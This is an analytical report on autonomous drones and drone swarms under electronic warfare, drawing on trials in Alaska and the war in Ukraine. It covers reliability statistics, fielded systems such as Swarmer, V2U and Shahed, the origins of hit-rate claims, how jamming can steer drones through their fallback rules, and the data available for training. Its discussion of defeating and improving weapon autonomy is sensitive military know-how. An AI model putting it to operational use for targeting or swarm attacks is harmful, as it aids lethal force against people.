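In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, tested prototype drones and radios on a remote range in Alaska. Five companies took part in the four-day trial, and for most of them it was the first flight outside a laboratory, as C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports.

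Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) describes two attack drones, made by the companies AV and Dragoon, that performed poorly under electronic warfare. The AV drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and finally crashed into a hill. The Dragoon drone flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Stockman's New York Times report, *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*, mentions a miss of about 80 feet (24 metres), a nose-dive at launch and a crash into a mountain. Some of these may be the same incidents that Defense News describes.

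The reports describe individual drones, so they provide no evidence about coordination. They also do not establish how much the jamming affected the drones' performance. C4ISRNET attributes only some of the problems to jamming, and the official in charge told Defense News that it was too early to diagnose the causes. According to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon overhauls drone policy after Alaska test failures*, the soldiers' jamming equipment was often ineffective. Drones that hit their targets may therefore not have been jammed, and some that missed might have done so without any jamming. Measuring the effect of jamming would require repeated flights of the same drone with the jammer on and off, along with measurements of the interference that reached it.

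### Why trials reveal so little

Trials usually have too few runs to measure reliability. If a swarm completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all four of CODE's demonstration runs succeeded completely, the system could still fail half the time. The ten successful flights with a load are also consistent with a failure rate of one in four.

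Interference in trials is also limited. Organisers typically plan when and where it occurs, while an opponent would choose the most harmful moment. Jammers also disrupt other people's radios and navigation, so many countries ban their private use, and armed forces generally have to coordinate outdoor tests with radio and air traffic authorities. A university team can work in a shielded room, but that leaves little space for a swarm.

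Software can partly substitute for real jamming in flight tests. Each drone could discard incoming messages according to its distance from a simulated jammer, so that neighbouring drones lose their links together and for long periods. This would test a real swarm's coordination under a realistic pattern of message loss without illegal transmissions, but it would not test the radios.

Published results are also likely to favour successes, because companies and armed forces have commercial and security reasons not to publish failures. The problems in Alaska became widely known because journalists were there. A later event in Alaska combined electronic warfare with drone tests, but the public account of it, *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025), comes from the division that ran it.

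## Observations from the war in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine face jamming every day. The learned software aboard them mostly does one job on one aircraft: recognizing a target, steering the drone on its final approach, or helping it navigate without satellites. Groups of drones that coordinate with one another are small, and an operator normally sets their task. No public report shows that any of the systems below uses a learned swarm policy.

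### What the two armies have fielded

Most strikes come from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that in June 2026 pilots still flew these drones by hand, while neural networks recognized objects and steered the final part of the flight. According to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, that final part is several hundred metres. The pilot marks a target, and the software tracks it in the camera image and flies the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

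AI-enhanced drones were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

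That finding is now out of date for terminal guidance. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that every mass-produced version of Russia's cheap Molniya drone has basic homing, and cites about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. The homing follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. A hand-written tracking algorithm could do the same, although Bondar calls the homing AI.

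Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that neither side has used autonomous swarms at scale, and that Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones are salvos rather than swarms, because each drone generally follows its own assigned route. Drones can also follow a synchronized plan without exchanging any information. Observers on the ground may be unable to tell salvos, synchronized flights and autonomous swarms apart.

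### Small groups under an operator

| System | Reported group | How the drones coordinate | Is the coordination learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Usually 3, up to 8 in combat, 25 in tests | Messages between drones | Sources do not tell |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Not given | Messages by radio, with targets from the operator | Sources do not tell; simple rules would be enough |
| V2U (Russia) | 6 or 7 | Probably by sight | Sources do not tell; the attack order resembles a fixed rule |

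The best-documented group uses software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, republished by To Vima as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, describes a common mission with one scout and two bombers. An operator assigns a zone to search and gives the command to engage when the drones find an enemy position. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones choose which bomber releases its bombs and when. They can also adapt if one runs low on battery. Three people run the mission instead of nine.

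One officer told the Journal that his unit had used the software more than 100 times. He said that early on, even without jamming, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Blumenkamp and colleagues' ground robots also lost more messages when traffic was heavy. The problem gets harder as groups grow. According to an Economist article carried by The Straits Times as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because of the networks that connect them.

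Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or roughly 150 a day. To reach that rate, about a thousand units would have to use the software as often as the officer's unit did. Many of the missions may therefore have involved single drones, although the company does not say how many did. Swarmer also says that data from the missions informs its machine-learning models, so part of the software is learned, but that part could be target recognition or flying skill rather than the division of roles. The company had a reason to stress the number of missions, which razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq* describes as its main argument to investors. It lost $8.5 million in 2025 on revenue of $310,000.

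Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more to the operator. Its drones navigate on their own to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast for individually flown drones. The company advertises resilient radio links, navigation without GPS and "swarm flight capabilities" in Commercial UAV News' *Sine Engineering*. The operator's command arrives by radio, so the group still depends on a link when it is time to strike. The published descriptions do not cover what the drones do if that command never comes.

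In 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt presented a concept for a large drone that would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that anyone has fielded it, and the Ukrainian soldiers she spoke to had not seen such a swarm.

### The V2U and its wing colours

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that searches for targets with a trained neural network. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published an analysis of it in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the drone "may have a swarm capability". A Ukrainian radio specialist known as Serhii "Flash" estimated in May that the drones flew 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

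V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile phone networks. Bondar reports that those recovered in October and November had none, and so had no link to jam. The drones appear to recognize one another by coloured markings on their wings and to fly at different heights so that they stay in view. Bondar says this is an inference. The Economist presents it as fact and adds that the colours set the order of attack. In its account, the drone with the first colour attacks the most important target, and the next drone takes over if it sees the first one miss.

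This arrangement replaces the radio link with a line of sight, which can also fail. The Economist reports that a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. The drone cannot tell whether its predecessor has attacked, been shot down or flown behind a cloud, just as a drone in the five-drone search cannot tell why a teammate is silent.

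When air defences hit one V2U, the others scatter and regroup, according to Bondar. She also describes how, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as evidence that the group made a decision. But the drones still had modems then, so an operator may have been involved. A fixed rule that makes each drone circle when it detects a target could also look like a joint decision.

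### A fallback that an opponent can trigger

A drone that loses its link needs some fallback behaviour, and an opponent who can cut the link can trigger that behaviour. In late 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* described how a Ukrainian unit does this. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, then fly forward again when the jamming stops. By switching the jamming on and off, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

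Each half of the drone's rule is sensible, but together they let the unit choose the drone's direction. This is because the rule depends only on whether there is a signal now, which the unit controls. As described, the rule does not account for how often the drone has already turned back.

The article does not name the drone model or report how often the method works, and the behaviour sounds hand-written rather than learned. This unit could find a weakness by watching what drones did when jammed, whereas the evaders in SUB-PLAY needed many simulated games to find one in their pursuers. A learned policy that always reacts to lost communication in the same way could be just as easy to exploit.

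Other fallbacks have different drawbacks:

| When the link fails, the drone | Reported example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the last place with a signal | Unnamed Russian drones | An opponent can steer it by interrupting the signal |
| Keeps its height, speed and direction | VGI-9, a targeting module for FPV drones, if the pilot switches this mode on | Nobody steers it until the link returns |
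| Continues to a target that the pilot has marked | Molniya and some Geran drones | Nobody can correct or call off the attack |

Jamming can also work without bringing a drone down. According to a map that the officer in charge of the unit showed The Kyiv Independent, Russian drones began to avoid his position after the jammer arrived. Such detours reduce a drone's effective range, but a count of drones lost would not include them.

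### Autonomous Shaheds over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026, Russian drones struck the centre of Kyiv, killing at least nine people. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, explained why jamming had not protected the city. He said Kyiv has one system against drones that use satellite navigation and another against drones that a pilot controls by radio. Drones with autonomous guidance get through because they need neither signal.

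Earlier technical findings make this plausible. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence reported a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, with onboard AI, according to Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. Ukrainian intelligence has since found an image-matching navigation system on the newer Geran-4.

Autonomy removed the drones' dependence on a signal that could be jammed, but perhaps made them less accurate. Beskrestnov wrote that they now hit Kyiv practically "at random". Because a city is such a large target, reaching it is weak evidence of precise navigation. His account is a single Facebook post, with no figures for how many drones of each kind arrived or how many the jamming stopped. It also concerns drones that navigate individually. A Ukrainian intelligence specialist who spoke to The Kyiv Independent still described coordinated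 swarms that search for and choose their own targets as a future concern.

### Where the 80% hit rate comes from

Many articles report as fact a prediction that AI would raise the hit rate of FPV drones from 30–50% to about 80%. The claim goes back to *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*, which Reuters published in July 2024. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* names the source as Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology accelerator. The Christian Science Monitor's later account of the interview makes clear that he was predicting the 80%, but within months articles were reporting it as already achieved.

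| Date | Source | Without AI | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Makarchuk | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Prediction |
| October 2024 | Defense Mirror's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* | 50% | 80% | Presented as already achieved |
| March 2025 | CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviewees agreed that the figures were correct |
| March 2025 | Developers quoted by Forbes | Not given | 80% | Makers' claim |

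None of these sources supports the 80% figure with a count of launches and hits. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so its figures reflect what many people in the field believed, but some of those people sell the systems. The report also says strikes became three to four times more successful, whereas its percentages imply an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. It adds that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. That fits the percentages, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average to hit once, but it is not independent support if someone calculated one claim from the other.

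The only user test in this group was far less positive. In Euromaidan Press (2025), which summarizes the Forbes article, the commander of Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit, called his unit's results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background. He also thought that a skilled pilot with good equipment could reach 80% without the software, although CSIS gives 30–50% for highly skilled pilots.

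The percentages may not measure the same thing. If 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 40 of those hit, the hit rate is 80% per marked target but 40% per launch. Comparing these two figures would suggest that the hit rate had doubled when nothing had changed.

A fair test would have the same pilots fly the same drones with the guidance randomly switched on or off, and count every launch. If the true rates were 40% and 80%, about 25 launches of each kind would usually show the difference. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year, so a shortage of flights does not explain why such results are missing.

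Terminal guidance probably helps, because it keeps working where local jammers often cut the link. In November 2025 a pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without it. His account supports this explanation, but one strike is not enough to estimate a hit rate.

### Reported failures and the makers' explanations

Skydio, a US manufacturer whose drones use AI to fly and recognize objects, says its older X2 drone lost communications and range under Russian jamming in 2022, which damaged its reputation among Ukrainian forces. The company told CSIS that it had built the radio to US military requirements from the early 2010s, written with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, and that it had warned of the problem. Its staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that can resist jamming and fly without GPS. Skydio attributes the failure to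 the radio, so the case is not evidence that the AI made bad decisions.

Makers' explanations suggest that the problems with target recognition lie in the AI itself. Oleksii Babenko, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone, admitted to Forbes that machine vision was developing more slowly than expected. According to the same article, Russia's Lancet attack drone had similar trouble with its lock-on function, but the problem has apparently been solved.

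Successes can be just as hard to attribute. The Lancet's maker credits it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, and other reports describe AI that guides its final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. In 2024, the US company Shield AI organized a demonstration of its V-BAT reconnaissance drone, which passed a test against seven jammers and then located a Russian air-defence battery. Both results are encouraging, but the company was demonstrating its own product, and one successful mission is little evidence of reliability.

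### Causes that war reporting cannot separate

When a drone's video cuts out, its pilot often cannot tell why. Enemy jamming may be the cause, but hills and buildings also block the signal, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. A damaged battery could look much the same to the pilot. A unit that records all of these as losses to jamming would overestimate how many drones software could save.

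Pilots and conditions also differ. By Makarchuk's figures, a new pilot may hit with 10% of drones and an experienced unit with 50%, a gap as wide as the one he predicted between experienced units and AI. If the best units receive the new software first, their skill will look like an effect of the AI. The Typhoon commander found targets especially hard to acquire in summer, so comparing a winter without the software to a summer with it would understate the software's benefit.

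Public information about the war is selective, as it is for military trials. Armies release videos of hits, manufacturers count missions, and officials have reasons to stress a threat or play it down. Reports that seem independent may share a source. Beskrestnov, for example, is the source of both the early sortie figures for the V2U and the account of the Shaheds over Kyiv. Much of the public information about the V2U also comes from drones that Ukrainian forces recovered, which leaves out any that exploded on their targets.

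A log stored aboard each drone could settle some of these questions by showing when the link failed and what the software did next. But a one-way attack drone destroys its log on impact, and a drone that comes down behind enemy lines leaves its log with the enemy.

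## Adaptation speed and training data in electronic warfare

Missing logs also make it harder to repair a policy that has stopped working, because engineers have to find out what changed before they can train for it. By the time the new version is on the drones, the opponent may have changed equipment or tactics again.

### How fast conditions change

The UK government gave the most specific public estimate in June 2025, when it said that drone technology in Ukraine evolves every six weeks on average. That figure covers drone technology in general, so it may include changes to airframes as well as radios.

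The officer who runs the jamming unit near Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent that when Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware, his unit can overnight lose the ability to bring it down. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told the same newspaper that any advantage in electronic warfare is temporary. Neither statement shows how long a jamming method usually works.

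Recovering from such a change takes longer. In a case from the Economist article *Fighting flight*, Ukraine needed weeks to understand what was happening and obtain new jammers.

More broadly, the military analyst Mick Ryan writes in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* that it is "a different war" every six months. RUSI's *In Ukraine war, a race to acquire smarter, deadlier drones* (2022) put the average life of a Ukrainian drone at about a week, whatever destroyed it.

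None of these estimates gives the working life of a particular radio under jamming, so six weeks is only a convenient figure for calculation. The working life probably varies along the front because, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), the mix of frequencies in use differs from one part of the war zone to another.

### How long an update takes

The table divides an update to a learned swarm policy into six steps. The durations are invented and add up to four weeks.

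| Step | What engineers do | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Recognize that missions are failing for a new reason | 5 |
| Recover data | Collect logs, video and operators' reports | 5 |
| Label or simulate | Mark what happened in the records, or reproduce it in the simulator | 6 |
| Retrain | Train the policy under the new conditions | 2 |
| Test | Check the new policy in simulation and in flight | 7 |
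| Install | Load it onto every drone | 3 |

Lee and colleagues needed about two days to train plain QMIX, so two days is a realistic retraining time for a small team. Faster computers would therefore save little time.

Noticing the problem can take much longer. In an early example, reconnaissance drones from the German company Quantum Systems worked well for months, then began crashing on their way back from missions "with little explanation", Mozur and Krolik report in *The Invisible War in Ukraine Being Fought Over Radio Waves*.

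A smaller decline is harder to detect. If a swarm's success rate falls from 80% to 60%, it takes about 30 missions to have a good chance of telling the decline from bad luck. A unit that flies one mission a day would need a month, while ten such units pooling their results would need three days.

Suppose conditions change every T weeks, each change makes the current policy outdated, and an update takes U weeks from the change. The policy is then current for a fraction 1 − U/T of the time, or never if U is at least T. If conditions change every six weeks and an update takes four, the policy is current for two weeks out of every six.

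Real changes come at irregular intervals. If they occur at random, six weeks apart on average, and engineers start a new update after each one, the share is e^(−U/T).

| Time to update | Current, changes exactly every six weeks | Current, changes at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 83% | 85% |
| 2 weeks | 67% | 72% |
| 4 weeks | 33% | 51% |
| 6 weeks | Never | 37% |
| 8 weeks | Never | 26% |

Random timing increases the share of time the policy is current, because some gaps between changes are long. The share also rises if many changes do not affect the policy. If only one in three does, regularly timed changes that affect the policy come 18 weeks apart, and an update that takes four weeks keeps it current 78% of the time.

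An outdated policy may still be useful. Suppose a swarm succeeds in 80% of missions with a current policy and 30% with an outdated one. If conditions change every six weeks and each update takes four weeks, the swarm succeeds in 47% of missions overall. Cutting the update time to two weeks raises this to 63%. Robustness training that raised the outdated policy's success rate from 30% to 55% would also bring the overall rate to 63%, even with four-week updates.

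### Changes that need no retraining

Many changes in electronic warfare affect only the radio. If engineers restore the link and messages arrive as they did in training, the policy needs no update.

| What changes | Likely fix | Does the policy need retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming spreads to the channel in use | A different setting or a new radio | No, if messages arrive as before |
| The new radio is slower or has a shorter range | None for the radio itself | Possibly, because delays and losses differ from those in training |
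| Silences last longer than in training | A better link, or training with long silences | Yes, if the link stays bad |
| An opponent exploits a hand-written fallback | A new rule | No, but the rule needs testing with the policy |
| Targets look different | New images for the recognition network | Usually only that network |
| Targets react differently to the swarm | Training against the new behaviour | Yes |

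Fibre-optic cables are the clearest example of a hardware fix. According to Ryan's article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, drones controlled through a cable have severely limited the effect of electronic warfare. But the cable connects a drone to its pilot, so it does not replace the radio links between drones in a swarm.

Hardware can also be slower to obtain than software. The officer near Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent that his electronic warfare unit waited ten or eleven months for 12 pieces of equipment that depended on American chips, and that he needed about 150. Ten months is about seven six-week cycles. A drone maker that depends on a scarce radio chip could face the same delay.

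### What a record of coordination would have to contain

Video from the war is plentiful, as the figures in the title of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicate. Pictures of tanks can help train a network to recognize them, but they do not show why two drones searched the same sector.

To find that out, engineers would need several records from the same mission:

- what each drone observed, and its estimate of its own position
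- the messages it sent, and those it actually received
- the interference at its receiver
- the action it chose at each step, and how the mission ended

Logs of received messages matter as much as logs of sent ones. Drone 1's log may show that it announced a move south, but only drone 2's log can show that the announcement never arrived. The drones' clocks also have to match, or the combined logs will show the drones in the wrong places relative to one another.

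Spectrum records are a particular problem because some of the knowledge exists only in operators' heads. Viktor Taran, who heads the Kruk drone operator training centre, describes soldiers using amateur-grade analysers that display a signal's shape. The operator judges from experience what is in the air. Engineers can use the display as training data only if someone saves and labels it.

Even with complete logs, collecting the 10 million steps used in Lee and colleagues' training would take about 830 missions, since a 20-minute mission at ten decisions a second has 12,000 steps. A log also records only what followed the actions the drones took. If drone 3 turned north, the log can't show what would have happened had it turned south, whereas a simulator can run both cases.

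Combat logs may therefore be more useful for correcting a simulator than for replacing it. Engineers could use logs from a few dozen flights to learn how long communication gaps last and which links fail together, then simulate those patterns instead of dropping each message independently.

Logs are also hard to share. Two radios may measure signal strength differently, and two policies that developed their own message formats cannot decode each other's messages. Retraining can change the format, so old message logs may no longer be useful even for the same swarm. An opponent could also learn which jamming worked from a record of where links failed, so armies have a reason to keep it secret.

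### Logs that never come back

The drones that fail worst are the least likely to return with a log. In a hypothetical example, 100 drones fly and 40 of them encounter strong jamming.

| | Strong jamming | No strong jamming | Share with strong jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that fly | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Drones lost | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| Logs recovered | 10 | 54 | 16% |

An engineer who trusted the recovered logs would conclude that strong jamming affects 16% of flights, when the true figure is 40%. A policy trained on those logs would get too little practice with the condition that destroys most drones.

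If the engineer knows how many drones flew with and without strong jamming, they can weight the logs to correct the proportion of each. Each of the ten logs from strong jamming then counts as 4 flights, and each of the other 54 as about 1.11. Weighting does not recover what happened on the lost flights. The ten surviving drones may have met weaker jamming than the lost ones, or met it closer to home.

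Drone losses in Ukraine have been high enough for missing logs to matter. In May 2023, Business Insider covered a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, though the drone expert James Patton Rogers thought the figures were probably too high. The figures are now old, and they only count aircraft, so the number of missing logs is unknown.

A swarm has an advantage over a single drone because, if one drone is lost, the other drones' logs still contain its last messages, including its position when it went silent. The logs do not show what the lost drone was receiving at the time. Each drone could transmit that information continuously as a precaution, but this would add network traffic and might fail when the data was most needed.

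### The combat data Ukraine has opened

Ukraine and its partners have expanded access to combat data since 2025. A June 2025 agreement with the UK allowed British companies to use data from the front to build drones for Ukraine. In March 2026, the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train AI models on battlefield data without direct access to the databases, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*.

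The team behind Ukraine's DELTA battle-management system developed the main platform, Avengers Labs. It contains more than five million frames in which people have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At 25 frames a second, these would make only about 56 hours of continuous video, so they are probably selected images from many flights.

In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that a system trained on these data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry names two common uses, neither of which requires several drones to coordinate. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the final stage. In the other, a drone enters an area and finds a target by itself.

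By September 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the Avengers Labs platform and three resulting products were in combat use, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The UK became the first foreign partner, with places for up to 12 companies. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that Ukraine had never opened this training infrastructure to another country.

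British companies must pass Ukrainian export-control checks and work in a secure environment from which they cannot download the data. To protect soldiers, Ukraine removes identifying information and releases the data after a delay, which adds to the time an update takes. Companies pay nothing but must give the Ukrainian army a license to software they develop with the data, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos to Train Artificial Intelligence*.

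Another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on detecting and intercepting drones. It offers visual and thermal images of aerial targets, taken in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to it by June 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Понад 100 українських компаній уже тренують АІ на даних Brave1 Dataroom*.

The UK wants to use Avengers Labs for more than recognition. In *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, the UK Ministry of Defence invites proposals in four areas. The table compares these areas with the imagery, video and object detections that the ministry describes.

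| Area in the British competition | Data needed to learn it from combat | Do the described data include this? |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Labelled images | Yes |
| Decisions shared among several systems | Joint records of routes, choices and results | Not mentioned |
| Coordination with limited communications | Messages sent and received, interference and actions | Not mentioned |
| Combining information from several sensors | Several views of the same scene at the same time | Detections from many sensors, but no mention of synchronized views |

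Fakti.bg, citing a New York Times report, says the archive also contains audio and text but does not describe either. The platform may hold useful records that neither government has described, but based on the public evidence, companies will have to get swarm coordination data from simulators or their own flights.

Ruslan Prylypko, of the Ukrainian volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka, told the Washington think tank CEPA that developers use the dataset for specific tasks. For instance, a company that wants to intercept Shahed drones needs thousands of examples of Shaheds, not pictures of tanks. By the same reasoning, a company that wants drones to coordinate under jamming needs examples of drones doing so.

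Imagery can still help a swarm indirectly. Training on it can improve recognition, which makes the detections that drones report to one another more reliable. Some footage also shows drivers swerving to avoid drones, according to United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI to Give Allies a Military Edge*. Engineers could use this footage to make simulated targets react more realistically.

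### Faster adaptation and what it costs to test

The six-week cycle would matter less if engineers did not have to wait for combat data. When they know roughly what has changed, they can simulate it immediately. They can also train policies in advance on a wide range of conditions. In support of this approach, vehicles trained with varying message delays avoided collisions on a real test road. But Blumenkamp and colleagues' robots succeeded much less often on a real radio network than in the simulator, so engineers need new flights each time conditions change to check that the simulator is still accurate.

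Software updates can also be fast. According to *Engines of war*, an Economist article about a CSIS report, Ukraine has embraced weapons whose software matters more than their physical design. This is evidence of a willingness to update software, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone can update a learned swarm policy.

Flight tests can take up much of the time saved. At ten flights a day without a failure, ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes three days. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes six days, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 30, which leaves 12 days of a six-week cycle. Engineers can shorten flight testing by testing in simulation first and giving the update to a few units before the rest, but those units then take more of the risk.

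An update also has to reach the whole team. Policies trained together depend on how the other drones behave, so a drone with an old version may act in ways that its teammates' policies were not trained to handle. Counting only how many drones have each version, a five-drone team can mix two versions in four ways. With three versions available, there are 18 mixed combinations. Updating all the drones together avoids the problem until someone replaces a lost drone with one from storage that still has an old version.

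On-board adaptation would remove the wait. Ukrainska Pravda reported in August 2025 that some drones could already change frequency by themselves, find targets after losing communication, and navigate despite interference. These functions work during a flight, but fixed rules or a neural network that is never updated could provide all of them, so they are not evidence that drones learn in combat.

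A learned policy could adapt in two ways. A network with memory can infer from recent messages that links have become unreliable and change its behaviour without changing its weights. Engineers can test this network before take-off, but it can adapt only to conditions similar to those in training. The software can also change the weights during use, but in Ma, Dai and colleagues' simulated pursuit games, this helped only a little against evaders trained to exploit the team.

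Changing the weights also makes earlier tests less informative, because the drone no longer runs the policy that engineers tested. Drones with different experiences could end up with different policies. An opponent could also influence what they learn, for example by jamming only when the swarm does something useful. Engineers would have to test how the policy changes over many flights, including flights in which an opponent tries to distort the learning.

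A safer design would let the swarm choose among a few policies that engineers have already tested. Four policies allow 12 possible switches from one to another, and engineers can test each of them. The drones would still need to switch together, but jamming may block the command to switch.
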